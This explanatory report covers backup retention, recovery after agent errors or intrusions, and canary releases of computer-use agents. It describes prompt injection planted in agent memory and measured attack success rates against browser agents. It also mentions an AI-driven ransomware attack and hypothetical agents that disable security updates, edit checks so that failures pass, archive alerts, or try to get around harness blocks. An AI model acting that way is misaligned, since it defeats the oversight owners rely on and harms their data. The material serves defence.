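Suppose the teapot shop keeps 24 hourly, 7 daily and 4 weekly copies of its files, and an agent damages the price list. If the owner notices after two hours, the shop still has an hourly copy from just before the damage. After ten days, the hourly and daily copies all contain the damaged list, but an older weekly copy is clean. After forty days, every copy contains the damaged list, and the owner has to work out the prices from old invoices.

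Four weekly copies are certain to reach back only three weeks. Right after the shop makes a new copy, the four are 0, 7, 14 and 21 days old. In general, *n* copies made every *T* days are certain to reach back (*n* − 1) × *T* days.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year. This schedule takes about 42 copies instead of 35 and reaches back at least eleven months. The table shows the age of the newest clean copy under each schedule. A full rollback would discard all work done since that copy.

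| Owner notices after | 24 hourly, 7 daily, 4 weekly | Daily for a month, monthly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2–3 hours | 2–26 hours |
| 10 days | 10–17 days | 10–11 days |
| 40 days | No clean copy | 40–71 days |

A full restore would discard 71 days of orders, so the owner would copy back only the price list and then add any genuine price changes made since.

Weekly copies can also miss short-lived files. If an employee writes a document on Monday, the agent deletes it on Thursday, and the shop makes its weekly copies on Sundays, no weekly copy contains it. The document can't be recovered once the daily copies expire.

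According to Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter about ordinary software, most account hijackings and data problems at Google are found within 60 days. In a study of 19 recoveries there, the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that nobody noticed for weeks or months. Google has a huge number of users who can report a missing file, so a small company may well take longer to notice.

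On 6 February 2012, a new version of Google Music's deletion software began removing tracks that users wanted to keep. The first report came on 6 March, 29 days later, so the shop's four weekly copies would have been too recent to help. The software had removed about 600,000 tracks, and Google found 436,223 of them on its backup tapes. The software had deleted the other 161,000 or so before Google backed them up. Google replaced most of those from its music store and had the app on users' devices upload the rest again.

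### Backups of an empty database

A backup can predate the damage and still be useless. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a Railway customer, mycal2, asked the company to restore a live database that had lost all its rows. The customer had backups from 24 and 25 April 2026, each about 1.1 GB, but every attempt to restore one failed.

On 20 June, Railway's support said that both backups were intact. Five days later, it said that the data had disappeared before the oldest backup was made, so every backup had captured an empty database. The size of the backups was misleading, probably because they included disk space that the deleted records had occupied.

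Railway rebuilt most of the records from traces still on the disk, but it couldn't recover some photo galleries and opening hours. Its staff admitted giving contradictory answers. They never explained what had deleted the data, and nobody in the thread mentions an agent.

### Damage that nobody sees

If an agent changes a single price from £30 to £39, the shop will go on working, so the mistake is harder to notice than an empty database, which is obvious once someone opens it.

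Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage with pairs of edits in which the second edit should restore the original document. In one pair, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. Each test chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected mistakes along the way.

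The three best models scored about 5% below a perfect match after two edits, and about 25% below after 20. The errors were few but severe. Python code was an exception, since 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 25% figure is out of date. But an owner could easily miss a 5% loss, and every later backup would then include the damaged file.

Settings can also change unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The system would seem more reliable until an intruder used a flaw that an update would have fixed.

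Several routine checks can find silent damage, though each misses something:

- *File comparisons.* The owner compares the current files with a saved copy. If the agent's job was to correct product descriptions, a changed price stands out. The comparison can't show whether a change the owner asked for is right, and few people will read 5,000 differences.
- *Row counts.* A fall from 500 products to 400 is easy to detect. A wrong price leaves the count the same.
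- *Invariants.* These are rules that should always hold, such as "every order refers to an existing product" or "an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines". A teapot priced at £39 instead of £30 breaks neither rule.
- *Test restores.* The owner loads a backup onto a separate machine and looks up some known records. This would have exposed the empty Railway backups, but it checks only the records someone looks up.

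Google warns that engineers abandon checks that keep rejecting harmless changes, so it advises checking only the rules that would be devastating for users if broken. Most of Gmail's checks run daily. For the shop, a nightly check would also ease the retention problem, because any error it catches is at most a day old and a daily copy is enough to repair it. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the checks, or it might make a failed one pass by changing the rule.

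### Who can delete the backups

Someone has to be able to delete snapshots, or the disk would fill up. On most systems the administrator can, so any program with administrator rights, including an agent, can too. Making a snapshot read-only protects the files inside it from edits but usually doesn't stop an administrator from deleting the whole snapshot. At PocketOS, one token was enough to delete both the database and its backups.

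Criminals have targeted backups for years. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It often deletes local snapshots and connected backups first, because a victim with a good backup has less reason to pay.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack called JadePuffer. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reports that it was billed as the first ransomware attack planned and carried out by an AI agent without human direction. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, reports that the attack lost the data it had encrypted. Paying the ransom would therefore probably not have brought the data back, and the victim would have needed a separate copy.

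### Keeping copies out of reach

The same defences work against a careless agent and a deliberate intruder, because both are limited by what their credentials allow.

| Defence | How the shop could use it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copies pulled by another machine | A backup computer logs in to the server and fetches the files | Damaged files, which it copies like any others; an intruder on the backup computer |
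| Separate credentials | The agent's account has no access to the backup account | Someone who steals or finds the second password |
| Write-once retention | The storage service refuses to change or delete a copy before a set date, even for an administrator | Damage already in the copy; loss of its encryption key |
| Delayed deletion | The service keeps deleted copies for another 30 days | A deletion that nobody notices in time |
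| Offline copy | The owner connects an external disk for each backup, then unplugs it | Loss of newer work; damage while the disk is connected |

If the server sends its own backups, it needs a login for the backup computer, and an agent working on the server might find that login. If the backup computer fetches the files instead, the server doesn't need the login. But the backup computer can then read all the shop's data, so nobody should use that computer to browse the web or run an agent.

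Clean copies can also disappear without anyone deleting them. If the shop keeps only the latest 24 copies, an agent stuck in a loop could make 24 copies of damaged data in a few minutes and push out all the good ones. An attacker could do this on purpose. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number.

Deleting the key to encrypted backups has the same effect as deleting every copy. The NCSC suggests keeping a master key on paper in a safe. It also recommends alerts for mass deletions, changed retention periods and backups that stop running. The alerts have to arrive even when an intruder controls the company's own systems. They shouldn't go only to a mailbox that the agent manages, since the agent might archive them as clutter.

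For a small shop, a write-once copy in a separate account and a disk that the owner connects once a month would cover most of these gaps, and no single password would give access to both.

The owner also needs reliable logs to work out when the damage began and therefore which copies are clean. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

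### What a restore doesn't fix after an intrusion

After an intrusion, even a restore from a clean copy leaves several problems:

- The intruder still has any data they copied, such as the shop's customer list.
- Stolen passwords work until someone changes them.
- The intruder may have gained access elsewhere, for example by adding a user to the shop's payment account.
- The copy may seem clean but contain the intruder's software.

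NIST's 2016 recovery guide describes an organisation that restores its directory, the system that manages everyone's accounts, while an intruder still has an account that controls it. The intruder keeps their access after the restore. The guide therefore advises organisations to regain trust in their accounts and control systems before they turn to business data.

Intruders may also wait before doing visible harm. Say one installs a hidden program on the shop's server on 1 May and deletes the orders on 30 May. The copy from 29 May contains almost all the orders but also the hidden program, while the copy from 30 April predates the program and lacks a month of orders.

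### Restoring or rebuilding

The owner doesn't have to choose between those two copies. They can install the software afresh and take only the orders from the copy of 29 May:

1. Disconnect the server and keep a copy of its disk as evidence.
2. From another computer, change the passwords, cancel access tokens and remove unknown accounts.
3. Install the operating system and the shop's program from a trusted image, in their current versions. An old image might reopen a security flaw.
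4. Copy back the orders and product data, but no programs or scripts, and check them.
5. Test the server before reconnecting it, and watch it closely afterwards.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends checking backups for signs of compromise and corruption before using them, then checking the restored system before it goes online. If a highly skilled intruder's methods remain partly unknown, NIST says replacing the hardware may be necessary.

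Restoring a snapshot is faster and suits an accident whose cause the owner understands. Rebuilding from an image is safer when an intruder had administrator rights, because nobody can list everything they might have changed. But the image has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't alter. If they could edit the shop's infrastructure code, rebuilding from it might recreate their access.

According to another NIST guide, recovered data has to be accurate and complete as well as free of malware, because attackers can insert, delete or alter records. If an intruder had replaced the bank account number in a supplier's record, a malware scan would not detect the change. The owner would have to compare the record with an older copy or call the supplier.

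### Hostile text in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the owner's preferences and lessons from earlier jobs. If an agent saves a hostile instruction from a web page in these notes, it may follow the instruction weeks later.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that common ways of managing memory, such as truncating it, summarising it or ranking entries by relevance, don't reliably remove hostile instructions. The agent can still seem useful at its normal work, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything.

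Restoring a copy of the notes from before the agent read the page would remove the instruction, along with everything useful the agent had saved since. The owner would first have to find out when the agent read the page. If the agent's supplier stores the notes online, restoring the laptop doesn't change them.

Removing hostile notes without losing harmless ones is difficult. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 310 attack cases on each of 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. On average, about half of the attacks led to the harmful result the attacker wanted. Repair removed the hostile content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but harmless memories survived in only 62.5%. Checking only for hostile content would therefore have overstated how well the repairs worked.

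*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) attributes the difficulty to hostile and useful memories becoming entangled. For example, one note might contain a supplier's real delivery times and an instruction to send that supplier the customer list. The paper proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing useful ones, instead of deleting whole notes at once.

*Zombie Agents* recommends recording the source of every note. The owner could then find everything the agent saved from the hostile page and check later notes that drew on it. Without such a record, it is safer to erase the memory and re-enter the important preferences by hand.

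## How is a canary release of a computer-use agent run?

A canary release is meant to limit how many machines a faulty version of an agent reaches. Restoring a laptop or rebuilding a server repairs only one machine, so if the faulty version reaches a thousand laptops at once, someone may have to make that repair a thousand times.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, it released an update at 04:09 UTC that made Windows crash, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed more than eight million devices in those 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

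CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update was a file of detection rules, and CrowdStrike classed such files as configuration data, not code, and sent them out all at once.

One of the new rules needed 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the 21st. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because the 21st entry was a wildcard in the tests and in earlier rules of this type. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read a 21st piece of information. CrowdStrike said it trusted the new rules partly because the earlier ones had worked.

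A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because a crashed computer is easy to detect. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the eight million devices, about 80,000 would have crashed.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July, ten days after the update, for about 99% of the Windows machines to be online again. CrowdStrike now releases rule updates in stages too, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

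### What counts as a new version of an agent

CrowdStrike's mistake would be easy to repeat with an agent, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on text and settings. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists six parts of an agent's configuration: the model, the instructions, the memory, the tools, the program that coordinates them, and the limits on what the agent may do. For a computer-use agent, the list should also include the system image, because it determines what appears on the screen.

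A change to any of these could make the tidying agent delete the wrong photos:

| Part | Example of a change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces it with a newer one | The agent stops checking whether two photos are identical |
| Instructions | "Delete duplicates" becomes "delete duplicates and similar photos" | It keeps one photo from each family gathering |
| Tools | A new delete tool bypasses the Recycle Bin | Mistakes become permanent |
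| Permissions | The agent gains access to a shared drive | It deletes colleagues' photos too |
| Memory | The agent notes that the owner doesn't need old photos | It deletes photos from before 2020 |
| System image | A Windows update changes the default button from "Cancel" to "Delete" | Pressing Enter now deletes the folder |

A better model can also cause new faults. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the digital bank Nubank, which moved a customer-support agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up a customer's details before answering, even though it wasn't instructed to. GPT-5 followed its instructions more strictly and skipped this step. Adding one instruction fixed the fault, and the agent then did better than before.

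The company should therefore give the whole combination a version number and record it with every job. If it rents its model, it should choose a fixed version where the supplier offers one. Otherwise the supplier might change the model for both groups during the canary release.

A supplier can also withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its launch, and began restoring it on 1 July. Anyone whose agent used Fable 5 had to stop the agent or switch models, and switching creates a new version that needs its own canary release.

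### The procedure

Most of Google's own incidents begin with a new version of a program or a change to its configuration, according to Google's chapter on canary releases. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, as Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report. Google's procedure was written for online services, but the steps also suit an agent:

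1. *Set measures and limits.* The company decides what to count and which results would stop the release.
2. *Choose a small group.* Its members should resemble the other users and do the same kinds of job.
3. *Run both versions at the same time.* The small group gets the new version, and everyone else keeps the old one.
4. *Compare the groups.* The company counts the same things in both.
5. *Widen, hold or withdraw.* If the new version does about as well as the old one or better, more people get it. If the result is unclear, the group stays the same size for longer. If it is clearly worse, the company goes back to the old version.

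Running the versions one after the other is quicker to arrange, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose the company replaces the tidying agent on every laptop on a Monday and compares that day with the weekend before. People use their laptops differently on workdays, so the new version might not be the cause of a rise in deleted files.

The company also has to look at each version's results separately, because a fault that affects a fifth of the canary group's jobs barely changes the average for all laptops. The period measured matters too, since a weekly count of recovered files taken on the second day of a canary release mostly reflects the old version's mistakes.

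A canary release should last at least as long as one complete job. For an agent that closes the shop's accounts each month, the release should include the end of a month. Google also strongly advises running only one canary release at a time, because overlapping releases make it hard to tell which change caused a fault.

Shared folders can hide a fault in the new version. If it deletes files from a shared drive, agents with the old version may fail because those files are missing. Both groups then get worse, and the comparison shows little difference. The company can reduce this problem by giving the new version to whole teams with their own folders. It also needs some limits that don't depend on the old version's results, such as a maximum number of lost files.

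### Shadow running, feature flags and parallel environments

In *shadow running*, the new version gets a copy of each real task, but its results don't reach anyone. This works well for a program that answers questions, but it is harder with an agent because each action depends on the result of the last. If the harness blocks the agent's first click, the agent never sees the next screen.

The company can instead give the shadow agent a copy of the laptop in a sandbox with no network connection. It could then see whether the agent deletes a photo folder, without harming anyone, but not how the agent handles a reply from a supplier. A shadow agent with a live connection would be dangerous because it might place every order a second time.

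A *feature flag* is a switch that turns part of a program on or off for chosen users, usually without a new installation. This makes it convenient for running a canary release and ending it quickly, but someone still has to choose a representative group and compare the results.

In blue/green deployment, a company keeps *two complete environments*, one doing the work and the other ready with the new version. The company then moves all the work across at once, and can move it back just as quickly. This is similar to a phone's two system slots, but for a whole service. The method needs twice the machines, and if the new version has a fault, the sudden switch exposes every user to it at the same time. Moving the work across gradually makes it a canary release. Both environments normally use the same mailboxes and databases, so moving back doesn't recover a deleted email.

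### Widening permissions in stages

The company can also limit what the new version may do. At first the tidying agent might only read the folders and list duplicates. Next it could propose deletions for the owner to approve, and only later delete files itself.

The drafting stage is useful because mistakes do almost no harm. If owners reject 8 of 100 proposed deletions, the company finds eight mistakes without losing a file. An owner who approves everything without reading it makes the agent seem more accurate than it is, so someone should check a sample of the approved deletions. Letting the agent read files also carries some risk if someone hijacks it.

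Anthropic widened permissions this way for its connection to Microsoft 365. At first, Claude could only search and read. In July 2026 Anthropic added tools to send email, change calendars and edit files, but an administrator must approve the new permissions and turn the tools on. In Teams, Microsoft's chat program, Claude can still only read messages.

Nubank gradually expanded what its agent could do for customers waiting for a new card. The first version could only search help articles or pass the customer to a person. Later versions could also look up the delivery and, eventually, order a replacement card.

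Each stage should widen either the group of users or the agent's permissions, but not both. If the company gives the agent to 200 more people on the day it first allows deletions, it won't know whether a rise in complaints comes from the new users or the new permission.

### A rollout plan for the tidying agent

Suppose the company has 1,000 laptops and the agent tidies each one once a week. It could release a new version like this:

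| Stage | Laptops with the new version | What the agent may do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | None; copies of 50 laptops in sandboxes | Move and delete files, with no network connection | 2 days |
| 2. Drafting | 10, belonging to volunteers | Propose changes for the owner to approve | 1 week |
| 3. Acting | The same 10 | Move files, including to the Recycle Bin | 2 weeks |
| 4. Small group | 50, chosen at random | As in stage 3 | 2 weeks |
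| 5. Larger group | 250 | As in stage 3 | 2 weeks |
| 6. Everyone | 1,000 | As in stage 3 | – |

The agent can't permanently delete files at any stage. During stage 2, ten laptops running the old version should also work in drafting mode, so that the company can compare proposals from both versions.

The limits below are examples. A company would base its own on the old version's results. With 50 laptops, a small difference between the versions may be due to chance.

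| Measure | What the company counts | Hold the release if | Withdraw the version if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted deletions | Jobs after which an owner recovers a file or reports one missing | The rate is above the old version's | Any file is lost for good |
| Denied actions | Actions that the harness blocks or the owner refuses | The rate is twice the old version's | The agent tries to get around a block |
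| User reversals | Jobs after which an owner moves files back or restores old names | The rate is 5 percentage points above the old version's | The rate is 10 points above |
| Task success | Jobs that the owner accepts as finished properly | The rate is 5 points below the old version's | The rate is 10 points below |

The company needs all four measures, because an agent that does nothing would never delete a wanted file but would score badly on task success. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends basing release decisions on how an agent worked as well as on its results. Denied actions can reveal a dangerous habit before it causes damage.

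Lonkar recommends setting the limits before anyone sees the results, since people who want to release a version may otherwise excuse a bad one. In Lonkar's scheme, a new version must be clearly better at something and not much worse at anything important. It must also pass every mandatory check, however well it scores elsewhere. Lonkar has tested the statistics only in a simulation, not on a real agent.

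Anyone on duty, including support staff, should be able to stop the release without asking a manager. The harness should stop it automatically when it detects a reason to withdraw, and each owner should be able to stop the agent on their own laptop. Restarting can be slower and could, for example, require agreement from the person in charge of the release and someone from another team. The agent's credentials shouldn't give it access to the stop switch or the measurements.

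### Withdrawing a version

To withdraw the new version, the company first stops new jobs from starting and pauses those in progress. The old version shouldn't simply take over a half-finished job, because it may misread the new version's checkpoint. The company then restores the whole earlier setup, including the instructions, permissions and a copy of the memory from before the release.

After these steps, the company still has to repair any damage the new version did. It has to use its records to find every job that version carried out, including jobs nobody complained about, and restore any missing files from the Recycle Bin or a snapshot.

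Those copies need to last longer than the stage. With the default Windows settings, most restore points from a two-week stage would expire before the company had its results. If the company kept the snapshot taken before each job for a month, it would have time to finish the stage and contact the owners.

### How companies have released agents so far

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser, to Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes this as "starting small". The agent had to ask before sending an email or placing an order, and it declined banking transactions. OpenAI planned to include more subscribers once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable on a large scale, but gave no figure for either. In July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT.

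In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a Claude extension for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports on 123 tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic wanted to bring these rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but didn't say how close. The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate.

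Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to all paid plans in December. It found that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, with the safeguards available in November. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against Claude Opus 5.

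These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show one steady improvement. In the harder 2026 test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The newer models did much better in the same test, which is good evidence that the protection improved. But Anthropic didn't report in its announcements how often the agent deleted something a pilot user wanted, which a canary release would have measured.

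The August 2026 release also widened the agent's permissions. Users previously approved its actions themselves, although from November 2025 they could approve a whole plan at once. Now a separate classifier checks each action against the user's request and approves it automatically, unless the user turns this off.

Other releases in 2026 were limited mainly by subscription. In March, Anthropic let Pro and Max subscribers try a version of Claude that controls the whole desktop. Claude needs permission for each new application, and some applications are off-limits by default (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). Google's Gemini Spark agent went to Ultra subscribers in May and later to Pro subscribers in the United States (9to5Google, *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US*). In November, Google began giving paid subscribers an agent that works in Mac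 apps (Levytam, *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, 2026).

GitHub (2026) released desktop control for its Copilot agent as a public preview in October. Copilot needs the user's approval before it controls an app, and an organisation can turn the feature off for all its members.

A limited launch reduces the number of people a fault can affect. But subscribers to the most expensive plan may use an agent differently from everyone else, and a new product has no old version to compare it with. The stages can also be very short. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works on a user's files, to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to Pro subscribers four days later, but damage like Google Music's missing tracks can take weeks to be noticed.

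Nubank's releases were closer to true canary releases. According to Gupta and colleagues, the bank gives a new version to 1–5% of users and watches customer satisfaction, errors, and how many customers need a person's help. It tried ten versions of its card-delivery agent, starting each with 1% of traffic and dropping those that did badly in evaluations. Compared with earlier versions, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who needed no human help rose by 29 points.

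| Release | First group | Published condition for widening | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the US | Confidence in safety and usability | Limited launch |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Attack rates "much closer to zero" | Announced pilot, no numerical stop rule |
| Claude on the desktop, March 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | None given | Limited launch |
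| Gemini Spark, May 2026 | Ultra subscribers | Not reported | Limited launch |
| Copilot on the desktop, October 2026 | Users of the public preview | None given | Open preview |
| Nubank's card-delivery agent | 1% of traffic | Good results in evaluations and live comparisons | Canary release, no numerical stop rule published |

None of these companies published a rule for automatically stopping its release, though they may have had such rules internally. Nubank's agent had an easier job than most computer-use agents, since it chose from a few prepared operations instead of clicking freely on a screen. The bank surveyed customers straight after the conversation, so a customer could rate the agent highly and discover a week later that the new card had gone to an old address.

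## Which agent failures can a canary release detect?

A canary release works best at detecting failures that happen often, appear quickly and affect something the company measures. In the rollout plan for the tidying agent, 50 laptops run the new version for two weeks, which gives 100 jobs. The company would very probably notice if the new version deleted a wanted folder in a fifth of its jobs, since about 20 folders would be lost. If the failure happened only once in 10,000 jobs, it would probably not occur during the canary release.

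### What a clean result proves

Suppose the 100 jobs finish and nobody has lost a folder. If each job fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* jobs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The resulting 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is accurate enough when there are more than 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

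So 100 clean jobs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30 lost folders a week across all 1,000 laptops. The table shows the chance of at least one failure in the plan's two larger stages, and how many failures the same version would cause in a year if it ran on every laptop.

| Failure rate | 50 laptops, 100 jobs | 250 laptops, 500 jobs | Failures in a year on 1,000 laptops |
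|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10,400 |
| 1 job in 100 | 63% | 99% | 520 |
| 1 job in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 52 |
| 1 job in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 5 |

A big supplier can do better. If its canary group runs 5,000 tasks a day, the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure on the first day is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

For a 95% chance, it needs about 30,000 tasks, or six days. The company with 1,000 laptops would need 30 weeks to run that many, even with the new version on every laptop.

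### Comparing two versions

Most failures also happen with the old version, so the company has to judge whether the new one fails more often. If the old version fails at rate *p*₁ and the new one at *p*₂, each group needs roughly this many tasks:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tasks in each group, and detecting a smaller difference takes far more.

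| Error rate rises from 1% to | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 280 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1.1% | About 163,000 |

Comparing 50 laptops with the other 950 helps a little, because the large group gives a precise figure for the old version. The canary group then needs about 1,600 jobs to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, which would still take 50 laptops 32 weeks. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends using a 1% canary to look for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaving subtle differences to later stages.

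### Why repeated tasks by one user count for less

These calculations assume that every task is independent, but tasks on the same laptop aren't, because they share folders, settings and an owner. Lonkar warns that treating several tasks from one user session as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Analysts of canary tests in the streaming industry therefore treat each device as one unit, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

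Suppose the new version deletes photos only on laptops with a second drive, and one laptop in 200 has one. A canary release that runs 100 jobs on each of 50 laptops has only a 22% chance of including such a laptop. A release that runs the same 5,000 jobs on 5,000 different laptops would almost certainly include several.

Most faults depend only partly on the laptop. If each laptop runs *m* jobs and the results on one laptop have a correlation of *r*, the total number of jobs is worth only this many independent ones:

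total jobs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the canary runs 5,000 jobs, 100 on each laptop, and results from the same laptop have a correlation of 0.1, those jobs provide about as much information as 460 independent ones. The company therefore usually learns more by adding laptops than by running the same ones for longer.

### Checking the results every day

People check canary results as they come in so that they don't have to wait two weeks to learn that an agent is deleting folders. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If both versions are equally good, a single test with a 5% threshold wrongly reports a difference one time in 20, and each further check is another chance to be wrong.

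In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson published a table showing how repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate in medical trials. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), ten uncorrected checks raise the rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings the overall rate back to 5%, as long as the company fixes the number and timing of the checks in advance.

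A sequential test lets people check the results as often as they like and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such tests for comparing versions of websites, so that people could act on data as it arrives. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes one that Netflix uses for canary releases.

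Their test estimates the share of measurements below any given value, such as the share of films that start within two seconds. After *n* measurements, the margin of error for a single check is:

√(ln(2/*α*) / 2*n*)

Here *α* is the accepted false-alarm rate. For a margin that holds at every check, however many there are, the paper uses:

0.85 × √((ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 × ln(1612/*α*)) / *n*)

With *α* at 5% and 1,000 measurements, the freedom to check at any time raises the margin from 4.3 to 8.7 percentage points. Bringing it back to 4.3 points takes about four times as much data.

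Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions and tested after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000. Two ordinary tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none. In real Netflix releases, the sequential test took about 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing and about 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

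An agent that runs once a week can't match those times, because a sequential test still has to wait for data. The test can also end without finding a fault. Netflix sets the largest difference it considers harmless, and the test ends once it can rule out anything larger. Ruling that out is stronger evidence that a release is safe than finding nothing in a short test.

Some limits need no statistical test. Under the tidying agent's plan, the company withdraws the new version if any file is permanently lost, and it can apply that rule at any time.

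### When the same agent gives different results

These comparisons are harder with agents because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times. One successful rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

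In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much randomness affects agents' scores. They ran each agent setup ten times on each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The score of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between attempts, while many papers report improvements of only 2 or 3 points.

Runs still varied with the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice turned off. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one run searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

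With the variation typical of these tests, detecting a 2-point change takes about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a 1-point change takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. The strongest model in the study was more consistent than the weaker ones, so current models may need fewer runs.

Large regressions, meaning falls in quality after a change, are much easier to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts 93% of support tickets correctly, but only 71% after the supplier changes the model without notice. By the formula above, 44 tickets from each version would be enough to detect this drop, as long as only one group gets the new model.

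Cost and speed also vary between runs of the same task. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded tasks with the same agents and models. The typical repeat took in about as much text as the original, but on one set of tasks at least 5% of repeats took in about five times as much. In a small canary group, a few such runs could make the new version look far more expensive than it is.

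*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating runs before declaring one agent better, and warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. The company can run both versions several times on the same rehearsal tasks and compare them task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests also checking properties that should hold in every run, even when the output differs. For example, after the tidying agent finishes, every original file should be in a folder or the Recycle Bin. The paper found no comprehensive method yet for handling random variation across an agent's model, tools, memory and surroundings.

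### Damage that appears after the canary ends

The rule of three counts failures, but a company usually counts reports of failures. Suppose an owner has a 1 in 30 chance each day of noticing a missing folder. By the end of a two-week stage, owners would have noticed only about a fifth of the deletions. If the company notices a share *q* of the failures in time, the upper bound becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *q*)

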